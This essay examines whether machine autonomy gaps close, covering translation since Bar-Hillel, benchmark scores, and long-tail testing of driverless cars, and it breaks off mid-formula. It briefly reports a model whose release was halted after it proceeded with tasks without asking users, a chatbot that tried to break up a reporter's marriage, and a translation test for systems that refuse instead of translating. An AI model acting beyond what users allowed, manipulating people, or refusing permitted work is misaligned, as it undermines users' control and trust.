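# Does the gap to full machine autonomy ever close? Whether the remaining problems grow harder faster than machines improve

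## The claim that the gap never closes, and how to test it

Machine autonomy is the ability of a machine to do a whole job in its real setting without a person stepping in. Engineers have pursued it in translation, driving, robots that handle objects and, more recently, software and office work. In all of these fields, machines took over part of the job fairly early and people kept doing the rest. An old argument explains this by saying that machines solve the easy parts of a job first and each success exposes or creates harder problems, so full autonomy keeps receding. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a version of this argument about translation in 1960, and later writers have made it about cars, robots and software.

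Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system can do when somebody tests it. Researchers usually express capability as a success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The gap is the distance between what a system does alone and what the whole job requires, and the remaining problems are the parts of the job that machines cannot do unaided at a given date. Many of the newest cases concern agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* pointed out that a better scaffold can make an agent more capable with the same model. A test score therefore always measures the model and scaffold together.

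A system can be very capable but have little autonomy. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an opinion column, contrasts a machine that writes, programs and runs a computer under human supervision with one that an employer can leave alone, like an employee with the keys to the office. The column's example is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI halted in September 2026 after tests in which it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user.

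### Two modern statements of the argument

Steve Newman made a careful version of the argument in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on his blog Second Thoughts. He wrote that for some problems, nobody can see the full size of the task until somebody has solved parts of it, so progress raises the estimate of what is left. His main example is driving. Engineers whose car cannot stay in its lane don't discover the problem of windblown rubbish, and a car that cannot handle rubbish cannot drive enough miles to encounter a fire crew. He describes the history of cancer research similarly. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers learned that "cancer" is a label for many diseases. From this, Newman concluded that human-level AI was probably decades rather than years away, but he did not conclude that it would never come.

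In August 2021 the neurologist Steven Novella asked, in *Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, why the driverless cars that forecasters had promised for the early 2020s had not arrived. Technology can improve geometrically, he wrote, meaning by a constant factor in each period. But problems can also get geometrically harder as engineers push success rates towards 100%, and it is hard to predict how these "competing geometric issues" will resolve. He compared the problem to an American football field on which each ten-yard segment is twice as long as the one before, so that a runner who seems nearly finished at the 90-yard line still has 5,120 yards to go. Novella still had "little doubt" that cars would cross the finish line, at least to some extent.

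Mind Matters' *Automated Driving and Other Failures of AI* (2021) went further, claiming that full self-driving "seems to be getting more out of reach" even as machine learning grows more powerful. The article gives the example of a vehicle that rammed a bus while avoiding a pylon, but a single accident cannot show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

### Four meanings of "harder"

These writers agree that the problems get harder, but the word covers four different things, and they have different consequences.

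Sometimes the remaining problems are harder on average only because people solved the easy ones first. Imagine ten problems with difficulties from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. Once engineers have solved the five easiest, the average of the rest is 8, although no single problem has changed and the total has fallen from 55 to 40. In a 2023 article for the IMF, the economist Anton Korinek similarly described how, since the Industrial Revolution, people have automated simple tasks and moved workers on to the more complex ones that remained.

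Much of what Newman describes is the same sorting, except that engineers don't know about the hard problems at the start. Fire crews, for example, were on the roads before any driverless car was. Suppose a job contains 1,000 problems, of which engineers can name 50. They solve 40 and discover 100 more in the process. Their list of known problems has grown from 50 to 110, but the number left to solve has fallen from 1,000 to 960. Anyone who judges progress by the list will think the engineers are getting further from finishing.

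"Harder" can also mean that the job tolerates fewer failures. While a person supervises, a machine may fail fairly often because the person catches its mistakes. Once the person leaves, the same failure rate may be unacceptable. Engineers measure reliability in nines, and each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Going from 99% to 99.9% success adds only 0.9 percentage points but requires removing nine of every ten failures. Testing also takes longer, since observing ten failures takes about 1,000 attempts when one in 100 fails and about 10,000 when one in 1,000 does. The problem is worst in settings such as public roads, where a great many kinds of event are each rare but together common. Novella illustrated this kind of difficulty with gene therapy, which was set back about two decades by a few severe side effects, one of them fatal. However, if the required failure rate stays fixed,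 it is a finite number of nines away.

The job may also grow. An employer who gets usable drafts from a machine may begin to ask it for finished reports, and the machine may then fall short even though it met the earlier requirement. The familiar case in debates about AI is moving the goalposts, in which people redefine the goal after a machine has reached it. Newman recalls that in the early days of computing, people assumed a computer would need to master thinking to play chess, since every chess player they knew of was a person. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs that had very little to do with general intelligence, and chess stopped counting as proof of it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every such advance. He adds that the leading AI companies now try to erase that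 boundary by declaring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind, has arrived or is close.

People disagree about whether this redrawing is fair. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers two explanations. Critics may change the definition to exclude the newest machine, or the revisions may reflect a growing understanding of intelligence. Newman takes the more charitable view that people discover a goal was incomplete by reaching it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a shared rule for judging whether an advance counts as intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, they and their critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

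One series of benchmarks shows how much the measured gap depends on whether the goal stays fixed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, sets puzzles that people can solve and that current machines mostly cannot. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced its third test, which puts an agent into a small game-like environment without instructions, so that the agent must work out both the rules and the goal by acting. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral scaffold and 99.9% with another one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scaffold behind the higher score keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score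 would not prove general intelligence, and it kept to that position because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. A chart of scores on this fixed test therefore shows more than half of the gap closing in under six months, on either scaffold. A chart of the distance to "real" intelligence could show no movement over the same months if its author revised the goal after every test.

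Finally, progress can create new problems. Newman mentions people who put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars to confuse them. He knows of nobody who foresaw this trick, which is pointless when a driver can get out and remove the cone. His later essay, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, recalls the early Bing chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage during a long conversation. As he understands it, the companies behind the chatbot had tried only short, functional exchanges. That flaw was presumably there before the reporter found it, so the cones are a clearer example of a new problem. But Newman expects more surprises of both kinds as machines move into leading roles. For instance, code that AI mostly maintains might accumulate duplicate functions and subtle bugs, or it might end up better maintained than any human team would manage.

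### Novella's field at different speeds

In Novella's picture, the segments represent the difficulty of the remaining problems and the runner represents the machines' progress. The ten segments measure 10, 20, 40 yards and so on up to 5,120, for a total of 10,230 yards. The first nine add up to 5,110, so a runner at constant speed spends just over half of the total time on the last segment. At 10 yards a minute, the runner passes the 50-yard line after 31 minutes and needs another sixteen and a half hours to finish, though a spectator extrapolating from the first half would expect it to take only another half hour.

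If the speed now doubles every minute, the runner covers 10 yards in the first minute, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. Each segment then takes one minute, and the runner finishes in ten minutes. The table adds three more runners.

| Runner | Time for the last segment | Time for the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 10 yards a minute | 512 minutes | 1,023 minutes |
| Starts at 10, gains 10 yards a minute every minute | about 13 minutes | about 45 minutes |
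| Starts at 10, doubles speed every two minutes | about 2 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| Starts at 10, doubles speed every minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Starts at 1,000, halves speed every minute | never gets there | never gets past the 76-yard line |

If each segment is twice as long as the last and a runner's speed doubles at fixed intervals, the time per segment soon settles at the length of that interval. If each segment were three times as long as the last, the same runner would settle at about 1.6 doubling times per segment (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which is slower but just as steady. Progress is therefore steady when difficulty and capability both grow exponentially, even at different rates. If the runner's speed instead rose by a fixed amount per interval, each doubled segment would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before, but the runner would still finish a field of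 ten segments.

All five runners face the same field, where each segment is twice as hard as the last, so the remaining problems get harder for all of them. Only one runner never closes the gap, and that runner started a hundred times faster than the others.

The picture leaves out the inputs needed to sustain this speed. Capability grows because people put in more computing power, data, money and labour. If the input has to double for every segment, progress is steady only as long as somebody can keep doubling it. Newman came close to the picture of steady progress in 2025, when he discussed the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. He wrote that he would not expect successive doublings of task length to get harder, though he saw no obvious reason for them to get easier either.

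### What "never" requires

Novella's field has an end, and perhaps some work does not. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled both cases. They break human work down into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power that a machine needs for the task. Machines can do every task below a threshold I, which grows exponentially with time t:

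I = I₀e^(gt)

If complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out but never ends, the share of tasks above the threshold is proportional to e^(−λgt), where λ describes how quickly the tail thins. That share shrinks by the same proportion every year and never reaches zero. In the paper's illustration, about 39% of tasks start out beyond the machines, and the share falls by about 1% a year, which halves it roughly every 69 years. If complexity instead has a ceiling, as it might because the human brain has finite computing power, the threshold eventually passes it and no tasks are left. Korinek and Suh assume this happens after 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, following a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Because these dates are assumptions of the model, they are not evidence of when machines will be able to do every task.

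Even if the gap never closes for human work as a whole, the model implies that machines will eventually be able to do any single task. Each task has some finite complexity i, and the threshold passes it after ln(i/I₀)/g years. A job that consists of a fixed list of tasks therefore becomes fully automatable when the threshold passes the hardest one. The overall gap stays open in the model because some other job always has a harder task. Some jobs, possibly including driving, also keep presenting new situations from the tail. In those jobs the machine's failures become rarer every year but never stop, so whether the gap closes depends on how many failures people will accept.

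If a job has a finite requirement, difficulty alone does not mean the gap will never close. But capability might level off below the requirement. Roitblat (2025) argues that generative AI models have a ceiling of this kind. He writes that they depend on people to supply well-structured problems, architectures and training data, and that they treat every problem as one of learning language patterns, so they cannot reach the autonomy that general intelligence needs. If he is right, the limit applies only to "current and foreseeable" models of this type, and only until engineers find another type. A success rate that stays flat while effort keeps rising would be the sign of such a ceiling.

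The standard for full autonomy might also rise as machines improve. If people define the job as whatever machines cannot yet do, the gap stays open by definition, and its persistence is not evidence about machines. The claim is more serious when the job itself gets harder. Fraudsters adapt to the software that catches them, and professionals who use AI tools may raise the quality that customers expect from everyone. In such cases, the gap stays open permanently only if the requirements keep rising as fast as machines improve.

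The remaining possibility is that new problems arrive at least as fast as engineers solve old ones. Suppose each solution creates, on average, r new problems. A job that starts with 100 problems then takes 100 + 100r + 100r² + … solutions, which adds up to 100/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the engineers need 200 solutions, and with r at 0.9 they need 1,000. At r = 1 the list on average never gets shorter. The claim therefore depends on whether r stays below 1, and an anecdote about a fix that caused a new fault shows only that r is above zero. Korinek and Suh give a reason to think that fewer problems are new than it seems. Prompt engineering, a task that AI seems to have created, consists of defining an aim, writing a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before. Their argument covers the basic skills a job requires,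 but not new situations such as the cone on the hood, even if removing an obstacle is an old skill.

### Three questions for any case

One way to test the claim is to check whether success on a fixed goal has risen. The goal has to stay the same from the first measurement to the last, or the result will mix the machine's progress with changes in people's expectations. A rising score is evidence against a ceiling, at least over the range the goal covers, but it does not prove that the goal covers the whole job.

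Did each further step take more time, money, data, computing power or human labour than the last? These can move in different directions. If each added nine of reliability takes the same number of years but ten times as much money as the one before, progress is steady but increasingly expensive. All of these writers would predict that later steps require more. Rising requirements support the claim that the gap never closes only if they grow faster than the resources people can bring to the problem, with no sign of levelling out.

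Progress can expose problems that were always part of the job, or create new ones that add to it. Discovering the first kind corrects an estimate of the job's difficulty but doesn't make the job harder. Engineers can often tell which kind they have found by asking whether a competent person doing the same work would have met the problem before the machine arrived. For example, drivers had to find their way around fire scenes before self-driving cars existed, so progress exposed that problem.

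## Machine translation: a limit declared in 1960

In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent $3 million a year. In autumn 1958 he visited almost all the major American research centres, and assessed their progress in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

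Bar-Hillel wrote that machine translation researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed". Many researchers felt that a working system was close, because they had made quick progress and an expert could often make sense of a machine's English version of a Russian text. He called this an illusion. His standard was fully automatic, high quality translation, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with nobody correcting it. That standard, which can still be used today, did not require perfection, since human translators make mistakes too.

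In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel explained why partial success misleads people. A twenty-word Russian sentence with two possible English renderings per word on average has a few tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain. More than 99% are gone, so the job looks nearly finished, but the program's methods cannot settle the last four words. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake. He predicted that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%. He also predicted that a few percent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did, and only this second prediction, if correct, would keep the gap open permanently.

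### Smooth output that is 95% right

Some groups accepted that they could not yet have both full automation and high quality, so they gave up some quality. Their programs would print smooth, complete text that had, according to a slogan in the field, a 95% chance of being correct. For example, a program could print the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word.

Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous, because fluent sentences give a reader few signs that one of them is wrong. If 5% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall independently, a page of 20 sentences contains one error on average, and only about 36% of pages contain none. He preferred output that was visibly rough wherever the translation was uncertain, with several renderings listed for a post-editor (a person who corrects machine output) to choose from. He wrote that the machine should never decide "on purely frequential reasons".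 He expected the post-editor's share of the work to shrink as machine time got cheaper and human time more expensive, but he saw no good reason to think it would disappear.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's demonstration uses a story of four short sentences. A boy named John searches for his toy box and finally finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen", and in the fourth John is very happy. Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader immediately picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program would let a computer do the same.

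Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, had argued that an ambiguous word's meaning can be settled by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge that isn't in the text. The story doesn't mention size, but the reader knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neighbouring words can also mislead. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, so a program that translates "pen" only by which words appear near it will get one of them wrong.

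When he put this to colleagues, they asked why engineers could not supply the machine with the missing knowledge. He replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. A machine might in principle make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to make it do so in the same circumstances as a person.

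Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that as long as they occurred sometimes, a translation service that claimed human quality would need a post-editor. This is hard to reconcile with his own standard, because a machine judged against the average quality of a fallible translator can mistranslate an occasional "pen" and still match that translator by making fewer mistakes elsewhere.

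### The first step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later extended Bar-Hillel's complaint about early optimism into a general criticism of artificial intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy" for the belief that early success guarantees eventual success. Dreyfus compares this to assuming that a person who climbs a hill will reach the sky by continuing.

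Early success is only weak evidence of final success if research programmes that eventually fail often show it too. Suppose that 20 of 100 programmes will reach their goal, and that all 20 do well at the start, as do 64 of the 80 that will fail. Then 20 of the 84 programmes with early success reach their goal, so early success raises the chance of final success from 20% to about 24%. Dreyfus goes further and holds that there is no reason to think researchers are making progress towards AI at all, or that AI is possible. That doesn't follow from the fallacy, because early success can fail to guarantee the last step without ruling it out, and an obstacle to one method may not obstruct another.

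### Thirty-five years later

Two researchers returned to Bar-Hillel's forecasts at a symposium in Israel in June 1995. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, quotes a 1962 article in which Bar-Hillel predicted that fully autonomous translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Bar-Hillel also wrote in the article that the field was at an impasse it was unlikely to leave "without a radical change in the whole approach".

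Macklovitch judged that the field was still in that position. He knew of no estimate that gave machines more than 5% of the translation market, and he thought even that figure generous, because correcting the output usually cost too much. The exceptions were narrow subjects with restricted language, such as the weather forecasts that Canada's METEO system translated, and readers who would accept lower quality. Programs that reasoned about the world worked only in toy settings. Statistical translation already existed, but he considered it a new technique for an old aim rather than a radical change.

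The other reassessment, Nirenburg's *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996), agreed that nobody could compile a complete database of world knowledge, but held that an incomplete one could still be useful. Nirenburg doubted that statistical methods would cope with the open-endedness of language, and he expected a shortage of texts with translations to hold them back. But he noted that the best chess programs competed on equal terms with grandmasters despite containing little knowledge of strategy. If statistical methods succeeded in translation, he wrote, systems built on handwritten rules might be superseded, as had the chess programs that tried to use such knowledge.

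The record up to 1995 pointed to a limit on systems whose knowledge people had to write down. Decades of effort had brought hardly any progress towards high-quality autonomous translation, so anyone checking the 1960 claim against that record would have found it confirmed.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the later methods with one example: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based system that analyses one sentence at a time may translate "duck" as the bird. An example-based system searches for similar sentences that people have already translated and builds a translation from them, so it fails when its collection has nothing similar. A statistical system uses a large body of translated text to calculate the most probable translation in a given context. In their made-up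 illustration, the French verb for ducking has a probability of 0.9 when "football" appears nearby, and the word for the bird has a probability of 0.1.

Neural networks extended this approach to longer stretches of text. The language models that now do much machine translation learn from very large collections of text, most of it not translations. They use a mechanism called attention, which, for each word, weights the other words in the passage and averages their numerical representations accordingly, so the representation of "duck" can depend on the word "football" in the next sentence.

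These systems decide by frequency on a huge scale, which Bar-Hillel said a machine should never do. He was right that the story about the pen doesn't contain the answer, but a large enough library contains many traces of it, because people often write about toys in playpens and almost never about boxes inside writing pens. Training turns these traces into something that works like knowledge of sizes, although nobody listed the sizes. His argument wrongly assumed that people would have to supply the encyclopedia deliberately.

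The pen sentence is no longer much of a test, because papers about translation have repeated it for decades and it is probably in every large model's training data. It is also unclear whether the models understand what they translate. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the models' performance calls Dreyfus's critique into question "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", which judges output alone, as Bar-Hillel's standard does.

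### Machines against professional translators

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, gives systems new texts to translate and has people judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, and people judged the better ones in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, fiction, speech and social media posts. Where the organisers had enough material, they kept the documents that a separate model predicted would be hardest to translate. For 14 pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. They scored human translations the same way.

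| From English into | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because different people judged each language. Human translations were available for 15 of the 16 pairs. They ranked first alone in five pairs and tied for first in one, English to Korean. In the other nine, at least one machine did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the machines, alone or tied, in 14 of the 16 pairs.

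Kocmi and colleagues add that professionals produced the human translations, but not necessarily with the editing that a sworn or published translation gets. The annotators' tastes may also have affected the scores, and they often disagreed. On passages that all of them scored, the correlation between two annotators was only 0.36 for Russian and 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents and again placed Gemini clearly above the human translator, though the human version had slightly more passages of exceptionally natural Serbian. So machines have met Bar-Hillel's standard, the average qualified translator, for some languages and kinds of text. But beating the human version can mean little, as in Maasai, where both versions scored as largely unusable.

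The test keeps getting harder. WMT (2026) covered 23 translation directions and added instructions to the texts, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or preserve a file format. Failing to follow them counted as a translation error. Cohere, an AI company, wrote in *North Small Translate* (2026) that the best systems had mostly "solved" an older test, WMT24++, and that the 2026 test was significantly harder. Raw scores from different years therefore cannot show a trend, though comparing machines with human translators on the same text still can. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators of the 2026 test marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and rated nearly half of them major, though the total includes weak systems as well as strong ones.

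### What replaced the list

Researchers tried to solve Bar-Hillel's remaining problems one by one, with larger dictionaries, more rules and models of the world, but nobody succeeded. Nirenburg observed that the quality of the result had depended less on the method than on how much descriptive work people put in. Statistical systems and language models got that work from texts that translators and other writers had already produced for their own purposes. This helps explain why they still fail at Maasai, which has little written text. It can't be the whole explanation, because human translators also outperformed them in Japanese, which has plenty.

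Bar-Hillel's forecast of steeply rising effort fits the decades of handwritten rules well. It is harder to test on the newer methods, since the WMT evaluations measure quality, not spending, and the companies that train large language models spread the cost over many other uses.

Progress also brought problems that human translators never had. Kocmi and colleagues found systems that produced Swahili when the task called for Maasai, and the conference programme, *WMT26*, lists a test for systems that return a refusal instead of a translation. Quality also became harder to measure. The system that led the 2025 automatic rankings in all but one language pair ranked much lower in many of the human rankings, possibly because its developers had trained it with similar automatic scores. The reference translations used to judge quality are also no longer entirely human work. WMT (2026) told entrants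 in its evaluation task that that year's references were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected.

People may still add most by editing machine translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave human-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations that people wrote from scratch 13.3. The judge's developers caution that it may simply favour text that stays close to the original. Specialist work also needs checking. The organisers of the terminology task at WMT (2026) described general systems as nearly human for languages with plenty of data, but far from that level on scientific, technical and legal texts, especially over whole documents. In a contract, a fluent sentence with the wrong legal term is the kind of error Bar-Hillel warned about,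 and a client who cannot read the original still needs a translator to find it.

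## Driverless cars: why each repaired failure leaves rarer ones

Engineers can roughly estimate how often driverless cars meet difficult situations, whereas Bar-Hillel did not know how often his difficult sentences occurred. Engineers test a car on the road, study its failures and change the software to prevent them from recurring. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, calls this process drive/fail/fix. The frequent failures are found and repaired first, so the remaining ones are rarer. These take longer to find, each mile of driving provides less data about them, and proving that they are gone takes more driving.

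### Two cars with a surprise every million miles

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, so each meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. During the test it meets every kind about ten times. If the surprises arrive at random, the chance of missing even one kind is less than 1%, and with luck engineers can repair them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its 1,000 surprises are almost all different, so repairing every one removes only about 1% of the kinds. After about ten times as many repairs as the first car needed, the second car travels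 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

Koopman calls the second car's pattern of very many rare kinds of surprise a heavy tail. Counting surprises before the repairs would not distinguish the two cars, but sorting the surprises by kind would, because only the first car's surprises soon start to repeat.

Koopman's slide about real roads has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". By 2026 he was more confident, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* he writes that he expects a heavy tail on open roads, partly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Twenty features that may each be present or absent make more than a million combinations (2²⁰). For example, a car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should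 wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car that recognises pedestrians, poles and stop signs may still confuse these two scenes.

### Repairs that cover many cases

Some repairs remove more than one kind of surprise, though Koopman assumes in his arithmetic that each removes only one. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain and no construction zones. Training the system to detect people in yellow clothing would presumably also help with raincoats, work vests and other cases that nobody had listed.

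Suppose the second car's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into families of equal size, and each repair fixes a whole family. The table shows how far the car travels between surprises after the same billion test miles, if every repair works and none causes a new fault.

| Kinds that one repair covers | Number of families | Miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
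| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 22 billion |

If each family contains 1,000 kinds, the second car is in the same position as the first. A heavy tail therefore blocks progress only if repairs generalise poorly.

Supporters of machine learning expect learned driving systems to generalise well. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) blamed the slow progress of self-driving on too much hand-engineering, too much reliance on road tests and the high cost of running a fleet. It proposed a system that learns the whole driving task from human demonstrations, using large, cheaply collected datasets and simulators built from recorded driving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger version of this argument in October 2025, when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Patel suggested that much of the past decade had gone into basic perception and common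 sense, which today's general models supply with little extra work. If somebody waves a car down the road in an unusual way, he said, such a model should have some idea of what to do without specific training. Karpathy was not sure how much the models supply without extra work, since they are still fallible and have many gaps.

Koopman (2026) is more doubtful. He points to a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that systems that learn the whole task at once, from camera image to steering, may be hard to correct when they have learned something bad. If so, the table's assumption that every repair works is too optimistic. But one failed repair cannot show how far successful repairs generalise.

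### Stopping safely and staying in familiar places

A car can handle a surprise without understanding it if it recognises that something is unfamiliar and stops safely. If Koopman's second car did this for 99 of every 100 surprises, it would travel 100 million miles between dangerous failures without learning about any of the 100,000 kinds of surprise.

One design for this, which Koopman described in 2018, splits the software in two. A "doer", which may be a neural network, drives the car. A "checker", written as simple conventional software, defines safe conditions and triggers a safety response when the car leaves them. Engineers can then concentrate their strictest safety work on the checker. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, also suggest "safing missions", in which a car with a fault only has to reach a safe state rather than finish its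 trip.

Driverless cars have difficulty detecting when a situation is unfamiliar. Koopman (2026) writes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not trained for, and that this problem is far from solved. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

Robotaxi companies therefore employ remote assistants, whom a car can contact when it is uncertain, for example about whether a traffic light is red. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without them. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and the car usually cannot detect an assistant's mistake. Karpathy similarly told Patel that companies have moved the person out of sight rather than removed the person, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system. A car that needs an assistant is not yet fully autonomous,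 but the gap narrows if the calls become rarer.

Companies can also limit where and when a car drives, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. SAE, the engineering body that defines levels of driving automation, reserves Level 5 for cars that need no human anywhere. A Level 4 car needs no supervision inside its domain, and *Leveraging LiDAR-Based Simulations to Quantify the Complexity of the Static Environment* describes how it parks itself when the conditions are no longer met. If a restriction kept out 90% of the second car's surprises, the car would immediately travel ten million miles between surprises, an improvement of one nine. But each remaining kind of surprise would be as rare as before, so engineers would learn about it no faster. The excluded surprises also come back when the company expands. Koopman expects more trouble from unusual events as robotaxis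 enter more cities, and he warns that a power cut could confuse many cars at once, leaving too few assistants to help them.

### Driving data with little to teach

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events, not the shape of the tail. These events are rare whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000, so most driving data contains very little information about them. This "curse of rarity" gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events per mile to learn from.

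The problem arises from the way neural networks learn. Training software takes a batch of driving samples, calculates how small changes to the network would affect its performance on each one, and uses the average of the results to adjust the network. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the network should change. If only one sample in 1,000 contains a dangerous event, the other 999 add mostly random noise to the part of the estimate that matters for safety.

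Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the training gradient from the same driving data. The first uses every sample, while the second counts the routine samples as zero. They prove that the variance (a measure of random error) of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, where ρ is the share of samples that contain a dangerous event. If that share is one in 1,000, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large, and this minimum rises tenfold whenever dangerous events become ten times rarer. They assume that the routine samples cancel out on average. They also assume that dangerous and routine samples produce gradients of similar size, which they consider roughly true early in training.

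That result compares two methods but does not show how much driving a car needs. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) estimates this for a simplified network. They wrote the article for Mobileye, which builds driving systems and promotes its own method for avoiding the problem. In their model, 90% of the samples show a common situation with two equally good answers, such as merging left or right. Each sample records only one of the two, chosen effectively at random.

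Over T samples, an event with probability p appears about pT times, and each appearance moves the network in the right direction. The coin tosses move it at random. Because random movements partly cancel, their total grows only like √T. The useful signal outweighs the noise when

pT > √T, so T > 1/p²

An event that occurs once in every 1,000 samples then needs about a million samples, and one that occurs once in every 10,000 needs 100 million. (The full formula also divides by the dimension of the data, which lowers both numbers by the same factor.) So an event ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

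Engineers can reduce the amount of driving needed by training only on the dangerous moments. Without the noise from routine driving, that amount grows roughly like 1/p, because they only have to wait until enough of the events have happened. If the events are ten times rarer, the cars must drive about ten times as far. Engineers still have to identify the right moments. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, the earlier version of their article, explain that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn which actions avoid a crash. Tesla has proposed finding useful events by comparing what human drivers do with what its software would have done, but Liu and Feng note that it gave no details.

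Human drivers are evidence that the curse of rarity depends on the learner as well as the road. Liu and Feng point out that most people learn to drive in under 100 hours, without experiencing thousands of crashes. They start with a general understanding of objects and other people. Liu and Feng consider language and vision models a promising way to give cars something similar, although these models still produce false information.

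### 275 million miles without a death

Even if engineers have removed the dangerous failures, they still have to show that they have. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Let p be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is only 5%, a car with failure rate p would be unlikely to have such a clean record, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. They need enough miles for

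(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

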